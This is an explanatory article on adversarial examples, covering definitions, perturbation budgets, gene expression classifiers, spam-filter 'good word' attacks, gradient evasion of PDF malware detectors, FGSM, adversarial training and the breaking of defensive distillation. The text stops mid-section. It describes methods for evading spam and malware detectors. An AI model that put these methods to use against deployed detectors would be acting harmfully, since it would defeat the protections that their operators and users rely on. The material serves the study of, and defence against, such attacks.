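# Adversarial examples: from image classifiers and language models to gene expression data

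## What an adversarial example is, and what gene expression data look like

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-known examples are photographs. A program that recognises a panda in a photograph may report a different animal after someone adds a faint pattern of noise, even though a person still sees the same panda. Researchers have also produced adversarial examples for programs that process text, transcribe speech or detect malicious software and, more recently, for models that process biological measurements. Some of these models predict a cell type or a diagnosis from gene expression, the amount of RNA that a tissue sample or a single cell has made from each of its genes.

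### From a list of numbers to a class

A classifier is a function that takes a list of n numbers, x, and returns one score for each class. For a grey picture of h by w pixels, x contains h × w brightness values; for a colour picture, it contains three times as many. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the standard notation for neural networks, in which the raw scores are called logits. A final step, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the final scores are positive and add up to one. The model chooses the class with the highest score.

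Training needs a measure of the model's error, called the loss. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The loss depends on both the model's internal parameters and the input. Training holds the inputs fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and adjust the input slightly to increase the loss.

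*Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018) gives a case small enough to check by hand. The input is (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1) and the classifier's weights are (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying each input value by its weight and adding the results gives a score s of −3, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−s) turns into a probability of about 5% for class 1. In a linear classifier like this one, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights. So to raise the score, the attacker adds 0.5 to each input value whose weight is 1 and subtracts 0.5 from each whose weight is −1. These changes raise the score by 5, to 2, and the probability of class 1 to 88%. With a thousand inputs and weights of the same size, changes of 0.005 would raise the score by the same amount.

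The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie, which here means a score of zero. A change of 0.3 per number is enough to reach it. Neural networks have boundaries with more complicated shapes, but many networks consist of ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The input space of such a network divides into regions, and within each region the network is linear up to a constant. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove that if the boundary lies within the same region as x, the straight-line distance to it is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the gradient. The boundary is therefore closer when the score is closer to zero or the gradient is steeper.

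### The definition and its budget

Nobody has said what the ten numbers in that example stand for, so nobody can say whether the altered list still belongs to its original class. The definition of an adversarial example cannot do without this. Write f(x) for the class that the model predicts, g(x) for the true class, δ for the perturbation (the change added to the input) and ε for the perturbation budget. Then x + δ is an adversarial example for x if

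- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: the change stays within the budget;
- f(x) = g(x): the model was right before the change;
- g(x + δ) = g(x): the true class is still the same;
- f(x + δ) ≠ g(x + δ): the model is now wrong.

This is essentially the definition of Petersen and Zech, who interpret g as how a human would classify the input. They also give g an extra value for nonsense inputs. An image of pure noise shows neither a panda nor a wombat, so it is not an adversarial example, however the model classifies it.

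Other definitions are wider. *SoK* (2024) counts any input crafted to make a model give a wrong answer as an adversarial example, and calls only those that start from a harmless sample "grounded". Under this definition, an advertising picture that a spammer creates from scratch to get past a filter is an adversarial example, even though there is no original input x to measure its distance from.

The double bars around δ stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. For example, adding the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4) to the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The L0 norm of this perturbation is the number of values it changes, which is 2. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.4. A second perturbation, (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), is larger in L0 (3) but smaller in L2 (about 0.17) and L∞ (0.1). A budget of ε = 0.2 in L∞ allows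 the second perturbation but not the first. The size also depends on the scale of the data. Switching a greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of 1 if brightness runs from 0 to 1, and of 255 if it runs from 0 to 255.

Once a norm is chosen, the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises the loss at x + δ. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used these rules, often without stating them. Researchers usually summarise the outcome with robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Finding the worst δ exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it quickly for every network,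 so researchers search approximately. Both measures therefore depend on the quality of the search, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

Researchers rarely check the condition on the true class. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that paying people to label every attacked picture is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from the clean picture and choose ε small enough that the label should still be correct. The norm is therefore an imperfect substitute for human judgment. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel makes a difference few people would notice, yet for most pictures it counts as a large perturbation in any of these norms. Pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very different from one another. This is tolerable for photographs because anyone who doubts a copied label can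 look at the picture.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the classifier labels it as anything other than a cat. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as dog, which is harder. How much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report three versions of each experiment: one with a random wrong class, one with the easiest and one with the hardest.

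Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs or a substitute model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides the attacks that query a model into score-based attacks, which use its confidence in each class, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. An attacker who has the scores can estimate the gradient, for instance by changing one input number slightly and measuring how the scores change. This takes many queries, though NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand. An attacker can instead train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and submit the result to the target. This approach relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. In a grey-box attack, the attacker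 has partial knowledge of the model, for example its architecture but not its parameters.

White-box attacks are less realistic but are a stricter test, because a fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can.

A small ε is an unrealistic limit on attackers outside the laboratory. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it as long as they can follow the fight. Someone who writes a malicious program can change nearly all of it as long as it still does its damage. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make a change that no human could detect, and they found no compelling case. Robust accuracy at a small ε is therefore better evidence of a model's sensitivity than of its risk from real attacks.

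All these attacks happen after training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead tampers with training to plant a hidden trigger, and later presents inputs that contain it.

### Pictures, words and genes

| | Picture | Text | Gene expression profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | a grid of pixels | a sequence of words | one number per gene, often for thousands of genes |
| Possible values | practically continuous, between fixed limits | discrete: nothing lies halfway between two words | whole-number counts, mostly zero in single cells; decimals after processing |
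| What has to survive the change | what the picture shows | the meaning | the cell type or diagnosis |
| Who can check | anyone who looks | anyone who reads the language | nobody, by looking |

Gradients are best suited to images, because an attacker can follow them in steps as small as needed. In text, a small step away from one word usually doesn't lead to another word. Raw gene expression data are more like text, because a machine counts whole molecules, but they resemble images once software has processed them.

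The cells of one body carry nearly the same genes but use different ones. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, and a gene expression profile lists how much RNA the laboratory measured for each gene. Bulk RNA sequencing pools the RNA of a whole sample and yields a single profile. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The changing landscape of gene expression analysis*, note that this profile is an average over thousands of cells and cannot show how the cells differ.

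Single-cell RNA sequencing (scRNA-seq) measures gene expression in each cell separately. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) describes the procedure. The laboratory breaks up the tissue and isolates each cell in a tiny well or droplet. Chemicals open the cell, capture its RNA and copy it into DNA, which is easier to sequence. Every copy receives a barcode that identifies the cell and, in many protocols, a second tag that identifies the original molecule, so that duplicating the DNA later does not inflate the count. After sequencing, software sorts the fragments by barcode and counts the molecules, producing a large table with a count for each gene in each cell. The table contains some errors because a barcode sometimes tags two cells, or none.

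A human data set of this kind can cover up to 25,000 genes. *Binomial models uncover biological variation during feature selection* reports that about 95% of the entries in a typical experiment are zeros. Some are zero because the gene was inactive, and others because the chemistry missed the few molecules that an active gene had produced. The same paper cites work showing that the low probability of detecting any one molecule is enough to explain the number of zeros. So if an attacker changes a zero to a one, the altered entry may look like ordinary chance variation in the measurement.

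### Processing the counts

Classifiers rarely take raw counts as input. Most pipelines first correct for the machine catching more molecules from some cells than from others. They divide each count by the cell's total, multiply by a fixed number such as 10,000, and take log(x + 1) of the result. With a multiplier of 10,000 and natural logarithms, a gene in a cell with 5,000 counted molecules stays at 0 if it has no molecules, while one molecule gives 1.10, two give 1.61 and three give 1.95. The first molecule raises the value about three times as much as the third. In a cell with 20,000 molecules, the first would raise it by only 0.41. For a gene at zero in the smaller cell, a perturbation of 0.1 on the processed scale corresponds to about a twentieth of a molecule.

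Many pipelines then scale each gene to a mean of zero and a variance of one across cells, which gives every gene equal weight. Luecken and Theis report no consensus on this step and prefer to skip it because the strength of a gene's expression may itself be informative. Scaling substantially changes the meaning of ε, since an L∞ budget of 0.1 then allows each gene to change by up to a tenth of its standard deviation, however many molecules that is.

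In the last step, analysts discard most genes and keep those that vary most between cells, typically 1,000 to 5,000. Seurat, a widely used software package, keeps 2,000 by default. Different selection methods often pick markedly different genes, so two classifiers built from the same cells may have different inputs.

An attack on the processed numbers is easy to compute, but the altered numbers may not match any table of counts that a sequencing machine could produce. Security researchers know the same problem from malicious software. As NIST describes, an attacker who can alter the features that a detector reads may not be able to build a working program that has those features.

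### Who fixes the true label

People can't recognize a B cell by reading 2,000 expression values, so its label has to be assigned another way, often by analysing those same values. In *adverSCarial*, Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on cell-type classifiers using data that included a standard set of 2,700 blood cells from one healthy donor. These cells had been labelled by using software to group them by similarity of expression, then naming each group according to its known marker genes. Changing the value of a marker gene in one of these profiles might therefore also change the "true" label that this procedure assigns.

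Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic evaluation of highly variable gene selection methods for single-cell RNA-sequencing*, use the term "double dipping" for a related circularity, in which a benchmark treats computed labels as the truth and so may favour whichever method helped to compute them. They looked for independent evidence and found little. Of the 19 data sets they assembled, seven had labels from cell sorting, in which the laboratory separates the cells into known types before sequencing. The other twelve had a second kind of measurement on the same cells, such as the proteins on their surface.

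Even a label obtained by sorting describes a cell, however, while an attacker edits the numbers measured from it. If the label still holds because the cell itself has not changed, then every edit preserves the label, even one that replaces a B cell's whole profile with a monocyte's. A classifier that then answers "monocyte" is counted as wrong, although its answer fits the profile it was given. A strict limit on how much an attacker may change rules out such extremes but does not determine where they begin.

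The alternative is to attach the label to the profile, so that the correct label is the most probable type for a cell with these values. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) takes this approach, requiring that the original label remain the most probable one for the altered input under the true data distribution. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, an observation moved from 0 to ε fails this test and so is not a proper adversarial example. The definition suits gene expression because it doesn't rely on a person judging the altered input by eye. But it requires knowing the true distribution, and for profiles of thousands of genes researchers have only an estimate, usually from another model that can also be wrong.

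## Spam filters and the discovery in image classifiers, 2004 to 2014

Researchers studied how spam evades filters almost ten years before the publication of the altered photographs that made adversarial examples famous. Judging whether an altered message is still spam takes no expertise. The sender wants to sell something, so any version worth sending still contains the sales pitch, and its true label stays the same.

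### Good words

A naive Bayes filter, the standard kind in the early 2000s, gives every word a weight equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that appears in 0.1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail has a weight of −2.3. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. It is therefore a linear classifier, and a spammer can lower the total by adding words with negative weights.

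In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described the contest between spammer and filter as a game. Each change to a message lowers the spammer's payoff, and getting the message through raises it by a fixed amount. The spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. Finding this set is NP-hard in general, but rounding the weights makes a good approximation fast to compute. If the spammer can only add words, and every added word lowers the payoff equally, the best strategy is to add the word with the most negative weight, then the next, until the message passes.

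The test data came from a linguistics mailing list and contained 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Before any attack, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the attack. For each incoming message, it works out which original spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities towards a verdict of spam. This filter missed 93 messages under the word-adding attack and 164 under the synonym attack. The result rests on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer knows the old filter's weights but is unaware of the new filter. When the two sides kept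 adapting to each other over many rounds, they never settled. Good words lost their value through overuse, spammers dropped them, and the words then became good again.

A real spammer rarely knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed only that the spammer can send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrive, which makes theirs an early decision-based black-box attack. The search starts from a legitimate message, treated as a heavily edited version of the spam. It undoes one edit at a time as long as the message still passes, then tries to replace pairs of edits with single ones. Lowd and Meek proved that, against a linear filter whose features are simply present or absent, the result has at most twice the minimum number of edits. They tested a version of the search on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against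 naive Bayes, the search needed a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 test messages. Against a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes directly, the medians were 10 changes and 119,000 test messages.

A spammer sending millions of messages would rather have one list of words that works for all of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek found such lists for the same two kinds of filter. Their search takes a legitimate message and changes it word by word into a spam message until the filter's verdict changes. The last two versions differ by one word, so both usually lie close to the decision boundary. The search then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the version that the filter only just blocks. If the message gets through, the added word is good. A longer search also finds the good words with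 the largest weights. A spammer who can't send test messages can instead compare word frequencies in public English texts with those in collected spam. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public word frequencies | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
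| Testing for any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing for the best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them. On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than the other filter at the same rate of false alarms. But it was much easier to evade once the spammer could test words, because it had given a few words very large weights.

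Frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked for Lowd and Meek. After an attack with good words, the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.8% less spam, and retraining on attacked messages reversed almost all of that loss. But the spammer in this test did not look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can relearn faster than spammers can search.

### Following the gradient past a malware detector

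A linear filter gives each word one fixed weight, so for an attacker who knows the weights, the best direction in which to change a message is always the same. Some researchers therefore expected nonlinear classifiers to be safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a 2013 study in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files, and they suspected that the detector's nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli think the attack failed because it was suited to linear classifiers.

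Šrndić and Laskov then joined Biggio, Roli and others in testing a better attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, replaced the fixed weights with the gradient, which gives the best direction at any particular point. Let g(x) be the detector's score, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker tries to

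- minimise g(x)
- while keeping the distance d(x, x⁰) at or below a budget d_max.

The attack computes the gradient of g, takes a small step in the opposite direction, returns to the edge of the budget if the step went too far, and repeats until the score stops falling. The attacker continues past the decision boundary because a defender could undo a narrow success by shifting the threshold slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which later became the standard attack on image classifiers, has the same form.

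Gradient descent can fail in two ways here. The score may be so flat around the starting point that the gradient gives no useful direction, or the descent may end in a region with no training data, where the score is unreliable. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term and minimised

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ, k shrinks with distance, h sets how quickly it shrinks and λ sets the weight of the whole term. The second term pulls the altered file towards places where legitimate files are common, so they called it mimicry.

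They tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files. The detectors counted occurrences of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF may corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only increase the counts, and only by whole numbers. The detectors' thresholds allowed false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files.

One detector was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade it. SVMs with an RBF kernel, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples and so allows a curved boundary, took more keywords to evade. Small neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust, but only because their scores were so flat that the descent stopped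 after a few steps. With the mimicry term, the attack evaded them too. An attacker who did not have the detector could train a substitute on 100 files, using the detector's outputs as labels, and do nearly as well.

Biggio and colleagues also attacked images. They trained a linear SVM on 100 handwritten digits and altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7 without mimicry, but with mimicry it became a blend of 3 and 7 whose true class was no longer clearly 3.

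### Photographs that looked unchanged

The altered photographs came from research on a different question. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks learn. They expected that a tiny change to a picture would not alter a good network's answer, since it does not alter what the picture shows. To test this, they looked for the closest image that a network would assign to a chosen wrong class. For an image x of m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a target label l, they wanted the perturbation r that

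- minimises ‖r‖₂
- subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The last condition is the box constraint, which keeps every pixel value within its permitted range. The condition on the label is difficult to handle directly, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The loss is small when the network assigns the target label a high probability. The minimiser was L-BFGS, which stores a few recent gradients to estimate how the function curves and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. Increasing c, which multiplies the size of the perturbation, favours a smaller perturbation over reaching the target label, so the method has to try several values. The largest c that still produces the target label gives the closest image, although Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest. For a neural network, the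 result only approximates the closest image.

They attacked networks trained on three collections of images. The smallest was MNIST, which contains 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They trained linear classifiers on it, as well as networks with two hidden layers and a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. They used AlexNet, a deep network, for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also attacked a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images, after adding a simple car detector to it. For every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example hard to tell from the original.

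They measured distortion as √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), roughly the typical change per pixel value. For 64 photographs that AlexNet came to label as ostriches, the average was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Digits needed larger distortions, averaging about 0.06 to take a network with two hidden layers from no errors on its training images to no correct answers, and between 0.06 and 0.14 for the linear classifiers. Random noise was far less harmful. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large as 0.06, made the digits almost unreadable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

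### Adversarial examples that fool other models

Each of these perturbations came from a search against one network and might not have affected another, so Szegedy and colleagues tested each model on the images they had altered for the others. The table shows the percentage of images that each model got wrong. 100-100 and 200-200 are the sizes of a network's two hidden layers, and weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small during training.

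| Images altered to fool | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Network 100-100 | Network 200-200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, very strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| Network 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Network 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
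| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| None (unaltered images) | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Some adversarial examples made for one model also fooled others, but the rate varied. Images altered for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never did. In the other direction the rate was 6.6%. The examples that transferred best came from the linear classifier with very strong weight decay. They were also the most distorted, but distortion alone does not explain why they transferred so well, because random noise twice as strong caused error rates of only 4 to 5% in the two networks.

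The models in this table had all learned from the same digits, so they might have shared the quirks of that collection. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B, which differed in size, on the first half, and network C, which had the same architecture as A, on the second. They then altered test images to fool A. These images fooled B 26.2% of the time but C only 5.9% of the time. Since C misclassified 2.1% of unaltered test images anyway, very little had transferred. When they increased the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rates rose to 98% for B and 43% for C, while random noise of that strength still caused fewer than 3% errors. So an adversarial example that only just crosses one network's boundary usually fails on a network with other training data, but a larger step in the same direction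 often succeeds.

The networks made few mistakes on new images, yet almost every image had one that the network got wrong right next to it. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but dense, "much like the rational numbers". A number picked at random from a continuous range is practically never a fraction, although there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. In the same way, a test set might never contain an adversarial example even if every image in it had one nearby. They said that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

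They also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The upper limits ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product of the limits for all eight main layers was almost 800,000. A real perturbation may not grow that much, because the limits are worst cases that may never occur together. But a small product would have ruled out adversarial examples.

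### Who was first

Many papers date adversarial examples to the work of Szegedy and colleagues on images. Biggio and Roli object that the field began in 2004, with work on spam. They co-wrote the 2013 evasion paper, so they have a stake in the dispute, but the dates support them. A spam message that gets past a filter because of 20 added words fits the definition of an adversarial example. The gradient attack on neural networks that detect malware also came before the altered photographs, though only by months.

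Biggio and Roli mistakenly write that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers. The paper describes a linear SVM for the digits and applies its nonlinear classifiers to PDF files.

Credit for transferability is also divided. Biggio and colleagues had already shown that attacks developed on a substitute classifier can work on the target when both are the same type but trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues extended this to different architectures and measured it systematically. They also introduced the name "adversarial examples" and were the first to show that changes almost invisible to people could mislead a leading image classifier. Misleading a spam filter with extra words had been less surprising, because a spam filter only counts words, whereas a network that recognised thousands of photographs correctly had seemed to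 be doing something closer to seeing.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer, which measures how sensitive the model is, while Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident mistake within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. Biggio and Roli argue that the second is the proper test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. The MNIST figures support their argument. Against the network trained on other data, an attacker using the smallest perturbation would have caused an error rate of 5.9%, and one who enlarged the perturbation would have caused 43%.

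### The argument from linearity

In December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks fail because they are too linear, and that a linear model with many inputs is easy to mislead. Until then, researchers had mostly suspected that the networks fail because they are extremely nonlinear.

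If each input can change by at most ε (an L∞ constraint), the perturbation that most increases the score of a linear classifier with weights w is η = ε sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, it increases the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each input stays the same.

In a classifier with 1,000 inputs whose weights are all 0.1 or −0.1, changing an input by 0.01 shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, up or down. If every input changes by this amount, the shifts add up to 1.0 when each change has the same sign as its weight, but mostly cancel when the signs are random, leaving a typical total of √1000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. The two perturbations are equally large in L0, L2 and L∞ and differ only in direction. An input with a score of −0.5, or a probability of 38%, rises to 62% under the aligned perturbation and typically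 stays between 37% and 39% under the random one. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels has more than 100,000 inputs. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the aligned shift would be 100 and the typical random shift about 0.3.

Random noise was harmless in the earlier experiments because it almost never lines up with the weights. It can therefore be much larger than an adversarial perturbation and still do less damage.

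Deep networks are not linear overall, but many of their parts are close to it. Designers favour units such as ReLUs because networks with nearly linear behaviour are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation designed for a linear model should therefore damage a deep network too. For a small perturbation η, the loss J changes by approximately η·∇ₓJ, so the gradient takes the place of the weights, and the best choice within the same budget is

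η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation per image, while L-BFGS needs a long search. For a linear classifier with two classes it finds the worst perturbation exactly, and for a deep network it is an approximation.

In their best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to alter a photograph of a panda. They attacked GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, with ε set to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit image can store. The altered photograph looks the same as the original, but GoogLeNet labelled the two differently.

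They also measured the attack on whole test sets. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The third test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. With ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% of the altered images wrong and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the incorrect labels.

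These budgets are much larger than the one used for the panda image. A change of a quarter of the full brightness range is plainly visible on a digit, and is about four times the distortion that L-BFGS had needed on other MNIST networks. Goodfellow and colleagues defend a change this large by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, and that people can still read the altered digits.

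On the linear view, adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions, and any perturbation that goes far enough along the gradient will reach one. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a single image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of ε. Networks that learn the same task should also end up with similar weights, so they should share many of the directions that mislead them. If adversarial examples were instead scattered everywhere at very precise positions, like fractions on the number line, two networks would have little reason to share them.

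To test the last point, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and to an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. When both models were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The softmax classifier is linear, so its higher agreement fits the argument, but the RBF network's figure is also well above chance for ten digits. They suggest that the RBF network also has a strong linear component, and accept that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

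RBF networks differed in having low confidence in their mistakes. FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a simple one misclassify 55.4% of the digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2% in these mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean images. However, such networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well. Averaging many networks helped very little. A group of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples when the attack targeted the whole group, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. These results make it unlikely that the errors come from chance features of a single training run. They do not show that linearity is the whole cause, and other researchers later proposed rival explanations.

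### The first adversarial training

Training a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels might correct the mistakes they reveal. Dalvi and colleagues used a related idea in 2004 when they trained their spam filter to account for a simulated attack. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly renewed pool of adversarial images into the training data of a small MNIST network. Its error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's layers. The L-BFGS search was too slow for larger experiments to be practical.

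FGSM removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of two losses:

J̃(θ, x, y) = ½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y).

Adversarial training recomputes the examples as the network changes, so they always target its current weaknesses. The error on ordinary MNIST test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached an average of 0.78%. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size had little effect on the FGSM error, as one would expect if random perturbations rarely point in a harmful direction. That error was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

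Adversarial training gave only partial protection, even against the attack used in training. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Adversarial examples also continued to transfer between networks. Those made for the original network fooled the trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made for the trained network itself. Examples made for the trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. All these tests used the same single-step attack as the training, and attacks that take many steps, such as PGD, later proved much harder to resist.

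## Stronger attacks and failed defences in vision, 2015 to 2026

The first adversarially trained networks still misclassified about 18% of FGSM examples. In late 2015, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which seemed far stronger. It cut the success rate of the attack they tested from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner broke it within a year, and dozens of later defences failed in similar ways.

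### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. The large network gives each training image a "soft" label, which is a list of probabilities, and the small network learns from these labels. For example, a handwritten 7 might get 80% for seven and 20% for one.

Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

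softmax(z, T)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where z is the list of logits. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it at that temperature to produce soft labels. The second network trains on those labels, also at 100, and then goes into use at a temperature of 1. The hope was that soft labels would prevent overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

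Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which tries to change as few pixels as possible. It uses gradients to find the pair of pixels that would most raise the target class's score and lower the others, changes that pair, and repeats. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

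In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) slightly modified a standard attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The modified attack made a distilled network give the wrong label they chose on 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In a longer paper, they explain why the original attacks had failed. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

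Logits this large deprive an attacker of a usable gradient through the softmax. If one class's logit exceeds another's by 5, the weaker class has a probability of about 0.7%. If the gap is 500, the probability is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Dividing the logits by the temperature before the softmax restores the gradient, and the L-BFGS attack works again. FGSM still fails after this change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

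### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner also designed a new attack that bypasses the softmax. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they look for the smallest perturbation δ that gives an image x the target label t. They minimise

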